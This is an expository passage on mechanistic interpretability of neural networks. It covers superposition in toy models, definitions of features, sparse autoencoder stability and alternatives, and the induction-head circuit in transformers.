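If five equally important features share two dimensions, the network can arrange their directions as a regular pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbors. The inner product of two directions is then about 0.31 for neighbors and −0.81 for non-neighbors. The table gives the readings for features 1 to 5, numbered around the pentagon, when each active feature has the value 1. In the last column, the bias is −0.45 and the directions have length 1.20.

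| Active | Without ReLU | With ReLU | With ReLU and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the two negative readings, and a negative bias can remove the two small positive ones. But in the last column, the bias also removes any feature with a value below 0.31. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks used a slight negative bias and adjusted the lengths of the directions to compensate.

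The total error over the five inputs that contain a single feature of value 1 also shows why the ReLU matters. A network that gives two features a dimension each and ignores the other three has a total error of 3. Without a ReLU, the pentagon has a total error of 7.5 from interference, and shortening the directions reduces this to 3 at best, which is no better than ignoring three features. With a ReLU and no bias, the pentagon's total error is about 0.95.

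Two active features are harder to read correctly. If they are neighbors, both readings are too high, but the network still identifies the right two. If they are features 1 and 3, the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is inactive. Because W₁ + W₃ equals 0.62 times W₂, the compressed list h is the same as if feature 2 alone had been active with the value 0.62, so no readout could tell the two cases apart.

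The pentagon is therefore useful only if such combinations are rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, as in one of the paper's experiments, two or more are active on 2.3% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this happens on 81% of inputs. Another experiment trained networks on five features of varying importance. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each was active 20% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 10% it represented all five as a pentagon. The changes between arrangements were abrupt. In a related experiment, making one of five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others changed the pentagon into two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out.

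### Computing with mixed neurons

A compressed layer would be of limited use if later layers had to unpack it before computing with it. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another small network to compute the absolute value of each feature. Two ordinary neurons can do this for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle 20 features separately. Their network had 40 neurons for 100 features. When features were common, each neuron handled a single feature. As features became rarer, more neurons handled several at once, until all of them did.

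In one of these networks, the researchers worked out how two features can share a neuron. For example, the neuron might compute h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and add ½h to the output for |x₁| and 2h to the output for |x₂|. If only x₂ is active, at −1, then h is ½. The output for |x₂| receives the correct value of 1, and the output for |x₁| receives ¼ when it should be 0. If only x₁ is active, at 1, then h is 2. The output for |x₁| receives the correct value of 1, but the output for |x₂| receives 4 when it should be 0. A second neuron cancels this larger error by strongly inhibiting the output for |x₂| whenever x₁ is positive. The inhibition can push that output below zero, but the final ReLU sets negative values to zero.

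Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from these results that real networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the larger network, every feature would have its own neuron and features would not interfere with each other.

### Four definitions and a loop counter

We know the toy model's features because the researchers built them into the data. We don't know a real network's features in advance, so what we find there depends partly on what we count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, much as the glossary of *Zoom In* does, but thought this too permissive. It would include "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of the features "cat" and "car" rather than a feature itself.

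In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind giving his own views, describes a difficult case. Computer programs often repeat a step and use a counter to track the repetitions, and a network might do the same. If it had to repeat an internal step four times, the count would matter to the computation but might not correspond to anything in the input or output.

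If we define a feature as a property of the input that people can understand, the counter is not a feature, however easy it is to understand, because it isn't a property of the input. Elhage and colleagues point out that this definition also excludes properties people don't yet understand. If AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure that no chemist had noticed, we would still want to call it a feature. It is also unclear which properties are simple enough to count as single features. Smith asks whether "dog" is one concept or a compound of many breeds. With three colors and three shapes, we could count six properties, or nine if we instead count combinations such as "red triangle".

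If a feature is **a direction**, the counter qualifies when the network stores the count along a direction. But so does every other direction in the layer, including the mixture of cat and car. The definition is also ambiguous, because the direction along which a network writes a feature may differ from the one that best reads it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that these can be almost perpendicular, and that two different features can have almost the same writing direction. For example, a network could write one feature along (1, 0) and another along (1, −0.01), which are only 0.6 degrees apart. The inner product with (1, 100) gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, and the inner product with (0, −100) does the reverse. These readings are exact, but an error of 0.01 in the second coordinate changes each of them by 1. The paper shows that neither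 happens if all the vectors have lengths close to 1.

Elhage and colleagues tentatively used a different definition, in which a feature is **a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron**. Curve detectors qualify, since they turn up in many vision models. The counter does not, because it isn't a property of the input. Removing "of the input" from the definition might not make the counter qualify, because a larger network could have enough layers to carry out the four steps one after another without counting them. The definition is also hard to apply. Elhage and colleagues admit that it is slightly circular and that it doesn't help with features that researchers have seen only in superposition. Even very large networks may keep many of their features in superposition.

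Finally, a feature could be **a variable that the network uses in its computation**. The counter clearly qualifies, and researchers can test for it by changing the count from 3 back to 2, which should make the network repeat the step once more. The drawback is that researchers can't always tell what such a variable means from the inputs that activate it. Smith paraphrases Wittgenstein to say that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. When he was studying how small language models handle relative clauses, several features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the inputs that activated them most suggested something much more specific.

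This last definition suits the five tests best, because intervention and screening off are both about variables. It also departs from the order of explanation in *Zoom In*, where researchers first identify the features and then study how weights connect them. If a feature is defined by the part it plays in a computation, researchers need some idea of the circuit before they can identify its features.

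### Support for the middle level, or a threat to it

Superposition can make features look more real than neurons. In the toy model, rotating the whole pentagon by any angle changes what each of the two hidden neurons responds to, but it doesn't change the output, which depends on the weights only through WᵀW, the table of inner products between features. A transformer's residual stream can be rotated in a similar way. A description in terms of features doesn't change under these rotations, much as a description of a circuit shouldn't depend on how the neurons are numbered. Elhage and colleagues call the features in superposition the "ground truth" of their toy model, rather than just a useful interpretation of it.

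Features can also make a description shorter, even though there are more of them than neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes the expected proportions as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 10,000 features, only ten of which are active on a typical input. With 8 bits per activation, listing all the neurons takes 8,000 bits for each input. Each active feature takes 14 bits to identify and 8 bits for its value, so listing all ten takes 220 bits. Storing the features' directions takes another 80 million bits, but only once. If we ignore errors, the feature description becomes shorter overall after a little over 10,000 inputs.

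Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated many of the toy model's basic results. The model doesn't show that real networks work this way, but some of its predictions fit what people had already seen in larger networks. For example, polysemantic neurons should be more common where features are rarer. In InceptionV1, they become more common in later layers, which detect more specific things. The first MLP block of a language model, which may have to distinguish the English word "die" from the same letters in German, Dutch or Afrikaans, also has extremely polysemantic neurons. These observations support superposition but could have other explanations. The group that built the model expected superposition to carry over to real networks but was much less sure that pentagons and other neat geometric arrangements would.

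Superposition also makes features harder to use as a level of description. If each feature had its own neuron, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons, but when features share neurons, researchers have to infer the feature directions from activations. They usually do this with sparse autoencoders, and they have no ground truth to check the results against. Even simple comparisons between features become unreliable, because the directions of two unrelated features may have a positive inner product.

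Interference affects circuits too. In the pentagon, the effective connection from feature 1's input to feature 2's output has a weight of 0.31, but the imagined larger network has no such connection. Anyone reading a circuit from these weights would have to separate connections that do useful work from side effects of the compression. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this a central issue in describing a model's circuits in general. They say avoiding it was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, which explain what a model does on one particular input.

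Interference also affects behavior. Elhage and colleagues searched for small changes to the toy model's input that would do the most damage to its output. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. We would not predict this if we described the model only by its features, as if each had its own neuron. We also need to know the angles between the features' directions. Superposition still makes features a better candidate than neurons for the unit of description, but the description has to include interference.

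### Are all features directions?

All this assumes that features are directions, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The assumption is reasonable because neurons compute weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can read a direction in a single step. A famous example from word vectors also supports it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

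Smith separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. He thinks the evidence supports the weak version well and the strong version much less. Finding many features that are directions doesn't show that a network has no other kind of feature, particularly if researchers mostly use methods that look for directions. Smith also points out that the strong version doesn't imply that people could understand every direction. For example, a network might store a loop counter along a direction, and we might have no idea what that direction was for.

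His main objection comes from Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*, which attacks the assumption that a system can know something only by having a part that stands for it. A chess player looking for a legal move presumably has some internal representation of the board. But choosing a move on an internal board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board, and adding another internal representation only postpones it. At some point the system must simply be disposed to do the right thing, which Dennett calls tacit representation. A network could therefore have circuits that always move knights correctly without a feature that stands for the rule about knights.

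Smith also discusses AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it selects a move because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions, that reason may not be written down anywhere in the system. This example shows that tacit representation is possible, but not that it is common. Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal search like this inside the weights of a language model.

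Tacit representation is a strong argument against the idea that a complete catalog of features would fully describe a network, but a weaker one against describing it with circuits. A circuit for moving knights could pass the intervention test even if no direction represented the rule. Smith suggests that circuits may be more fundamental than features, and that features are sometimes just a residue of what circuits do. If so, the middle level would consist mainly of circuits, and researchers could not always define a circuit as a set of features and their connections.

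The strong version is hard to test. A commenter on Smith's essay points out that existing methods can't distinguish a network that violates it from one whose features are all directions that people can't interpret. The commenter offers weak evidence against the strong version from experiments with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behavior. For many of the concepts tested, the vectors did not steer the model well, but this could also be because the researchers chose the wrong directions.

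### Features that lie on curves

Some features may be neither tacit nor single directions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* questioned in 2022 whether one direction is enough for every feature. For example, suppose a network places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. A reading along Monday's direction is 1 for Monday but 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so the network needs a second direction to tell those two apart. It represents each day as a position on the circle, which takes two numbers to read. The circle is an example of a manifold, the mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives.

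*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that such shapes are widespread in language models. To test whether they affect behavior, the researchers moved a model's activations gradually along a curve, from the average activation for one value of a concept to the average for another. When the model had to name a color from its numerical code or describe a temperature in words, its answers changed smoothly and predictably. These curves pass the intervention test, and the paper places them outside the linear representation hypothesis.

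*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives a reason why a network might use a curve. The paper studies how a language model keeps count to break lines of text in the right place. The model places the counts from 1 to N along a rippling curve that occupies more than one dimension but far fewer than N. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take N dimensions, and putting them all on a straight line would make them hard to distinguish. This count is a property of the text, unlike Smith's loop counter, but if a network stored a loop counter in the same way, someone looking for a single direction could miss it.

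These findings contradict the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis if "feature" means a single direction. They don't show that networks lack separate parts. Elhage and colleagues had distinguished linearity from *decomposability*, which requires that we can understand each feature without knowing the values of the others. A representation can be decomposable without being linear. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how language models represent two parameters, μ and σ. The direction that best reads μ rotates as μ changes, so reading it takes at least two dimensions. The paper proposes that, near a given starting point, a model's activation is roughly

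c(μ, σ) ≈ c(μ₀, σ₀) + u(μ) + v(σ)

Here u and v can both be curves, but each depends on only one parameter and lies in its own subspace. If this holds, researchers can still study μ and σ separately. This description is an approximation, and the paper suggests that the two parameters may also interact in non-linear ways.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* notes that a set of discrete features can be equivalent to one continuous curve, so researchers can sometimes choose between the two descriptions. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are a plausible example. We can describe them as ten features, one for each preferred orientation, or as ten samples of orientation, a single variable that runs around a circle. The list of ten features is closer to the weights, while the circular variable explains why the ten circuits are rotated copies of each other. An experimenter who turned off one detector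 could describe the change as the loss of a feature or as a gap in the circle.

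## Whether a network has one correct set of features

A network may not have a single correct list of features if we can describe the same curve detectors as either ten features or one circular variable. Researchers usually compile such lists with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so we can test for uniqueness by checking whether different SAEs find the same features in one network. If they don't, we need to ask whether the difference comes from the SAEs or from the network.

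### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that learns to copy the activations of a larger one. Researchers run the larger network on a great deal of text and record one layer's activation vector x at every token. The SAE turns each x into a longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then tries to recover x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

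The first line is the encoder. Each number in f is the activation of one *latent*, which is the SAE's candidate for a feature. The second line is the decoder. Every latent has its own direction in the layer's space, with a length of 1, and the decoder adds up these directions after multiplying each by its latent's activation. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss small:

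‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The part before the plus sign is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on each input.

Researchers choose the number of latents m and the penalty strength λ before training. A larger m leaves room for more specific latents. A larger λ makes fewer latents active at once but increases the reconstruction error. Some designs replace the penalty with a fixed rule. For example, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, so researchers choose k instead of λ.

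The loss contains no term for what the larger network later does with x. Researchers who treat the latents as the network's own features assume that these features also reconstruct its activations with the lowest loss.

### Six directions or nine

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses Smith's example of three colors and three shapes to show how this assumption can fail. Suppose a layer represents each object as the sum of a color direction and a shape direction, so that a blue square is b + s, and that all six directions are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. A dictionary of these six directions reproduces the blue square with two latents, each with an activation of 1. A dictionary of nine directions, one for each combination, reproduces it with one latent, which has direction (b + s)/√2 and an activation of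 √2.

| | Six directions | Nine directions |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty per object | 2λ | 1.41λ |
| Directions needed for ten colors and ten shapes | 20 | 100 |

An SAE with nine latents will therefore tend to learn the combinations, even if color and shape vary independently. The compression test favors the six directions instead. Naming an object takes about 3.2 bits either way, because choosing one of three colors and one of three shapes is the same as choosing one of nine combinations. But a dictionary of nine combinations takes more space to store than one of six directions. It also has no entry for a combination that was missing from the training data, whereas the six directions can represent it.

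Intervening on the activations to turn a blue square into a red one would not settle the matter. With the six directions, we subtract b and add r, while with the nine, we switch off "blue square" and switch on "red square". Both change the activations by exactly r − b, so they have the same effect on the network.

Even the six directions are not fully determined. If we add any vector v to all three color directions and subtract it from all three shape directions, every object keeps the same activation, since (b + v) + (s − v) = b + s. To rule this out, we would need inputs that have a color but no shape, or inputs whose color and shape vary separately in strength.

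### Different seeds

A random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

Latents have no natural order, just like the neurons in the shuffled network, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used an algorithm that finds the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is the inner product for directions of length 1. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but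 two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with different random seeds and found that only 42% of the latents were shared. When they compared nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. SAEs with more latents overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

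Many of the latents without a counterpart were still easy to interpret. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

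In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. This result is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two are not directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries and compared only decoder directions.

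Deleting stable latents from the SAE's reconstruction also did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions, than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The researchers deleted more unstable latents to make up for their being active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to superficial details of the text. The word "substring" occurs in 39% of their machine-written explanations, compared with 11% of those for stable latents.

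The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 features in 32 dimensions. They let 80 of the features point in any direction and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions in that plane reconstruct the data about equally well. A network that places the days of the week around a circle would produce the same instability, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* gives a similar account of why SAEs disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

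### Different dictionary sizes

Leask and colleagues studied eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They added latents one at a time from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE had missed, but if it rose, the smaller SAE already covered that information and the reconstruction now included it twice.

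Both happened often. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Some of the others were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. In an early example that Leask and colleagues cite, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. But some latents resembled several in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

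To take such combinations apart, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's parts identified the latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many latents therefore have meaningful parts. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, which leaves open how much of the Einstein latent its parts fail to capture.

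Splitting is fairly harmless if the narrower latents together cover what the broad one did. Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps in what a latent detects. Suppose one latent stands for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by building the L direction into the "lion" latent and leaving the first latent inactive on that word. The first latent then detects words that start with L, except "lion", so ablating it to study how the network uses first letters would give a misleading result for "lion". *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found more absorption in wider or sparser SAEs.

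No dictionary in these studies reconstructs the activations completely. In Leask and colleagues' series, the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 as the dictionary grew 128 times larger, but the last doubling only reduced it from 1.21 to 1.14. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs left about 11% of the variance unexplained. The effect on the model's predictions can look smaller because the baseline is a model with a whole layer's activations set to zero, which predicts very badly. GPT-2 Small kept 98% of its advantage over that baseline when the largest dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activations. For the compression test, we have to add the unexplained part to the description length, whether it consists of noise or of features that the SAE missed.

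### Random networks and random directions

The usual evidence that an SAE has found real features is that people or language models can explain its latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this evidence by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE. It then read texts with certain tokens marked and judged which markings fitted the explanation.

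For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. This is plausibly because a random network still gives a word much the same vector each time, so an SAE can find latents for particular words. Such latents track a real property of the text, but not one the network learned during training.

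Heap and colleagues found one clear difference between the trained and random models. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens than those in earlier layers, as we would expect of more abstract features, but this didn't happen in the random models. The standard scores don't reflect this difference, so a good score is weak evidence that a latent is part of something the network has learned to compute.

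In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE. One baseline fixed the decoder directions at random values, another did the same with the encoder, and a third let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these baselines did nearly as well as fully trained SAEs.

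| Measure | Trained SAEs | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single latents pick out known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precision of edits to the model's behavior | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline is less random than it sounds, because its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees and, like the other baselines, it still learns everything that is not fixed. Even so, the last row is a problem for relying on interventions alone. If partly random directions support edits about as well as learned ones, a successful edit cannot show that the learned directions are the right ones.

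Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK SAEs recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9%.

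Gerasimov and colleagues have the best evidence that SAE features are not an artifact of the method, even though these results might suggest they are. They repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents could still get high interpretability scores. If SAEs simply imposed their own structure on any data, we would expect similar stability in the trained and random networks.

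### Consistency, nesting and resolution

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that researchers have been too quick to accept disagreement between seeds. They cite a theorem about sparse codes, which applies to dictionaries in which no two different combinations of at most k latents produce the same activation. If the data contain enough different combinations, any two such dictionaries that reconstruct the data exactly, with at most k active latents per input, are identical except for the order and scale of their directions. The pentagon of five features does not meet the theorem's first condition for k = 2, because features 1 and 3 together produce the same activation as feature 2 alone.

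The theorem gives a good reason to think that sparsity can pick out one dictionary, but its conditions are far from those of a real SAE. It assumes exact reconstruction, which real SAEs never achieve. Its guarantee also relies on a set of k × C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is around 10³⁶³ examples. Fewer may be enough in practice. In a small test with 16 features, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97 from 50,000 examples, although the formula gives 940,800. But the theorem also takes m and k as given, so it doesn't settle whether to describe colored shapes with six directions and k = 2 or with nine and k = 1.

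Song and colleagues then trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, choosing the settings that gave the most consistent results, and got an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of latents above a threshold, so the two results don't contradict each other. Average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. When paired latents had similar directions, a language model also judged their explanations to be similar.

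High consistency saves researchers from having to interpret thousands of latents again after every run, but it doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives practically the same answer every time, and hardly anyone takes its directions to be a network's features. SAEs can also recover the true features without being highly consistent. In another of Song and colleagues' tests, SAEs with 160 latents matched 80 true features with a similarity of 0.95 but matched each other with only 0.77. When there are spare latents, several can represent the same feature, and the assignment differs between runs. Wimsatt's warning about methods that share a source of error also applies to agreement between runs, because runs that differ only in their seed share all of the SAE's assumptions.

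Gerasimov and colleagues found that more stable SAEs often reconstructed the activations less well. SAEs with an ordinary ReLU and a sparsity penalty, for example, had almost no unstable latents but had worse reconstruction than TopK SAEs. They avoided this tradeoff by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those most likely to reappear, and briefly retraining the result. Some latents became less stable again during retraining, which suggests that the unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

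Another reply is to learn coarse and fine features together. A nested, or Matryoshka, SAE has to reconstruct the activations with its first few latents alone, then with a larger group that includes them, and so on. In the colored-shapes case, the first six latents can reconstruct the activations perfectly by learning the colors and shapes, and later latents can add combinations such as "blue square". This discourages absorption, because the broad latents must work without the narrow ones. However, Matryoshka SAEs were among the designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial problem. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design that nests the number of active latents instead of the dictionary. The unstable share fell from 9.8% to 2.8%, while the variance explained fell slightly, from 0.892 to 0.876.

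Finally, one can accept that no dictionary size is correct. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several and choosing the one that suits the task. A finer description doesn't make a coarser one unreal, just as molecules don't make cells unreal, as long as a rule connects the two. For example, if "blue square" is active, then "blue" and "square" both apply. No such rule connects a latent to competing latents if it has an absorbed exception or if its nearest partner in another run has an unrelated meaning.

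### Dividing up the weights, or returning to neurons

SAEs decompose activations, which are what a layer produces, and not the weights that produce them. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which researchers introduced in 2025, and its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, divide up the weights. They look for components that add up to the original weights,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n

such that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. The attribution-based method uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input. The stochastic method trains the components so that the output barely changes when it randomly weakens those that should not matter.

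This approach has a way to break the tie between six and nine. Suppose W is a layer that simply reports an object's color and shape. Six components are enough, one for each color and each shape, and two of them are needed for any object. With nine components, the one for blue squares would have to produce an output for blue squares and nothing for the other eight combinations. No matrix can do this, because

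(b + s) + (r + c) = (b + c) + (r + s)

where c is the direction for circles. A blue square plus a red circle is the same vector as a blue circle plus a red square, yet the component would have to give an output for the first sum and none for the second. So the weights support the description with six parts. A network could instead have a neuron that computes max(0, b·x + s·x − 1), which is 1 for a blue square and 0 for all the other objects. That network really does use the combination, and a decomposition of its weights could reflect this.

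The answer now depends on what the network does with its activations, which is appropriate if a feature is a variable in the network's computation. If the components add up to W, they also leave no part of W unexplained. But researchers still have to choose how strongly to favor using few components. In 2025, they demonstrated these methods mostly on small networks with known mechanisms. It is too early to say whether components found in large models would be more stable than SAE latents.

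A simpler alternative is to go back to using neurons as the features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar case for the vectors that MLP blocks already store in their weights.

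Neurons have some advantages over SAE latents as features. They require no second network, dictionary size or seed, and they leave no reconstruction error. The set of neurons is also nearly unique. We can reorder or rescale them without changing what the network computes, but we can't freely rotate them as we could the toy model's hidden layer. If SAE latents are neither sparser than neurons nor much easier to interpret, there is much less reason to prefer the latents.

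But being uniquely defined is not enough to make neurons a good middle level, since single weights are uniquely defined too and make a poor one. A small set of neurons can account for a behavior even if each also does several unrelated things, like InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron. The residual stream also has no neurons, so a description by neurons covers only part of a transformer. Arora and colleagues' result is a good reason to try neurons first, but a weaker reason to think that they are a network's features.

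### A stable core and a contested remainder

The evidence counts against one correct set of features, at least of the kind that SAEs could find. SAEs with different seeds or sizes find different sets, and more training has not removed the disagreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues conclude that SAE features are underdetermined as mechanisms. They add that an explanation may be stable at one level and not at another, citing the reproducible subspaces as an example.

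The evidence fits a family of related feature sets better than a single correct set. These sets largely share the common, influential features, and many of their other features occupy the same regions. They differ in how finely they divide those regions and where they put the boundaries. Dennett would not object to calling several of these sets real. To show that one of them is *the* set of variables a network computes with, we need evidence from the weights or the later layers, which an SAE's loss does not include.

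The artifact view is still partly right about rare features, where agreement between runs is poorest. This limits what researchers can conclude from a missing feature. Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers have hoped to use a full list of features to check properties such as whether a model will ever lie. But if they find no feature for lying in one dictionary, a larger dictionary or one trained with a different seed might still contain one.

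## What a circuit explains and how the explanation is tested

A circuit, unlike a dictionary of SAE latents, is a direct claim about how a network computes. It specifies which parts pass information to which others, so we can predict what should happen when we change one of them. The curve circuit made such predictions possible in a vision network. The best-known circuit in language models is the induction head.

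### Induction heads

Suppose a language model reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The obvious next word is "Sally", although the name has appeared only once. In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed how a small transformer with two attention layers can predict it.

An attention head computes three vectors at every position in the text: a query, a key and a value. The inner product of the query at position i and the key at position j gives a score. The head turns its scores into shares that add up to 1:

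share(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

where m runs over position i and all earlier positions. The head then averages the values, weighted by these shares, and writes the result into the residual stream at position i after one more multiplication by weights. Queries and keys therefore determine where information comes from, and values determine what information moves.

Two heads in successive layers combine to predict "Sally":

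1. A *previous-token head* copies information from each token to the one after it. The vector at "Sally" now contains the information that "Aunt" came just before.
2. At the second "Aunt", the *induction head* in the next layer computes a query that matches the key of any token that came just after an earlier "Aunt". Only "Sally" has such a key.
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Sally" to the current position, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

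If we count each word and punctuation mark as one token, the text has 14 positions. Suppose the matching key gets a score of 5 and all the others get 0. The induction head then takes 92% of its information from "Sally". If we ablate the previous-token head, the match disappears, every position scores 0, and the share for "Sally" falls to 1 in 14, or about 7%. Whether two tokens have ever occurred together before should make no difference to how well the circuit works, because it uses only the current token and the token before each earlier one.

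In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic looked for induction heads in models of many sizes by giving the models repeated random sequences. The heads formed during a short period early in training. In the same period, the training loss, which otherwise falls smoothly, had a visible bump, and the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads together, had no bump. In small models, ablating the induction heads removed much of the ability to learn from earlier text. For the largest models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

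They also noticed that some heads that passed the test on random sequences did more than copy. One, for example, could match a word with its translation elsewhere in the text. Later work has narrowed the original claim. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with heads that encode which task a set of examples illustrates. Ablating the task-encoding heads impaired learning from examples more than ablating the induction heads did, particularly in larger models, although many of the task-encoding heads had been induction heads earlier in training. The circuit therefore explains very well how models continue a repeated sequence, but only partly explains how they learn from context in general.

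### Swapping a hidden value

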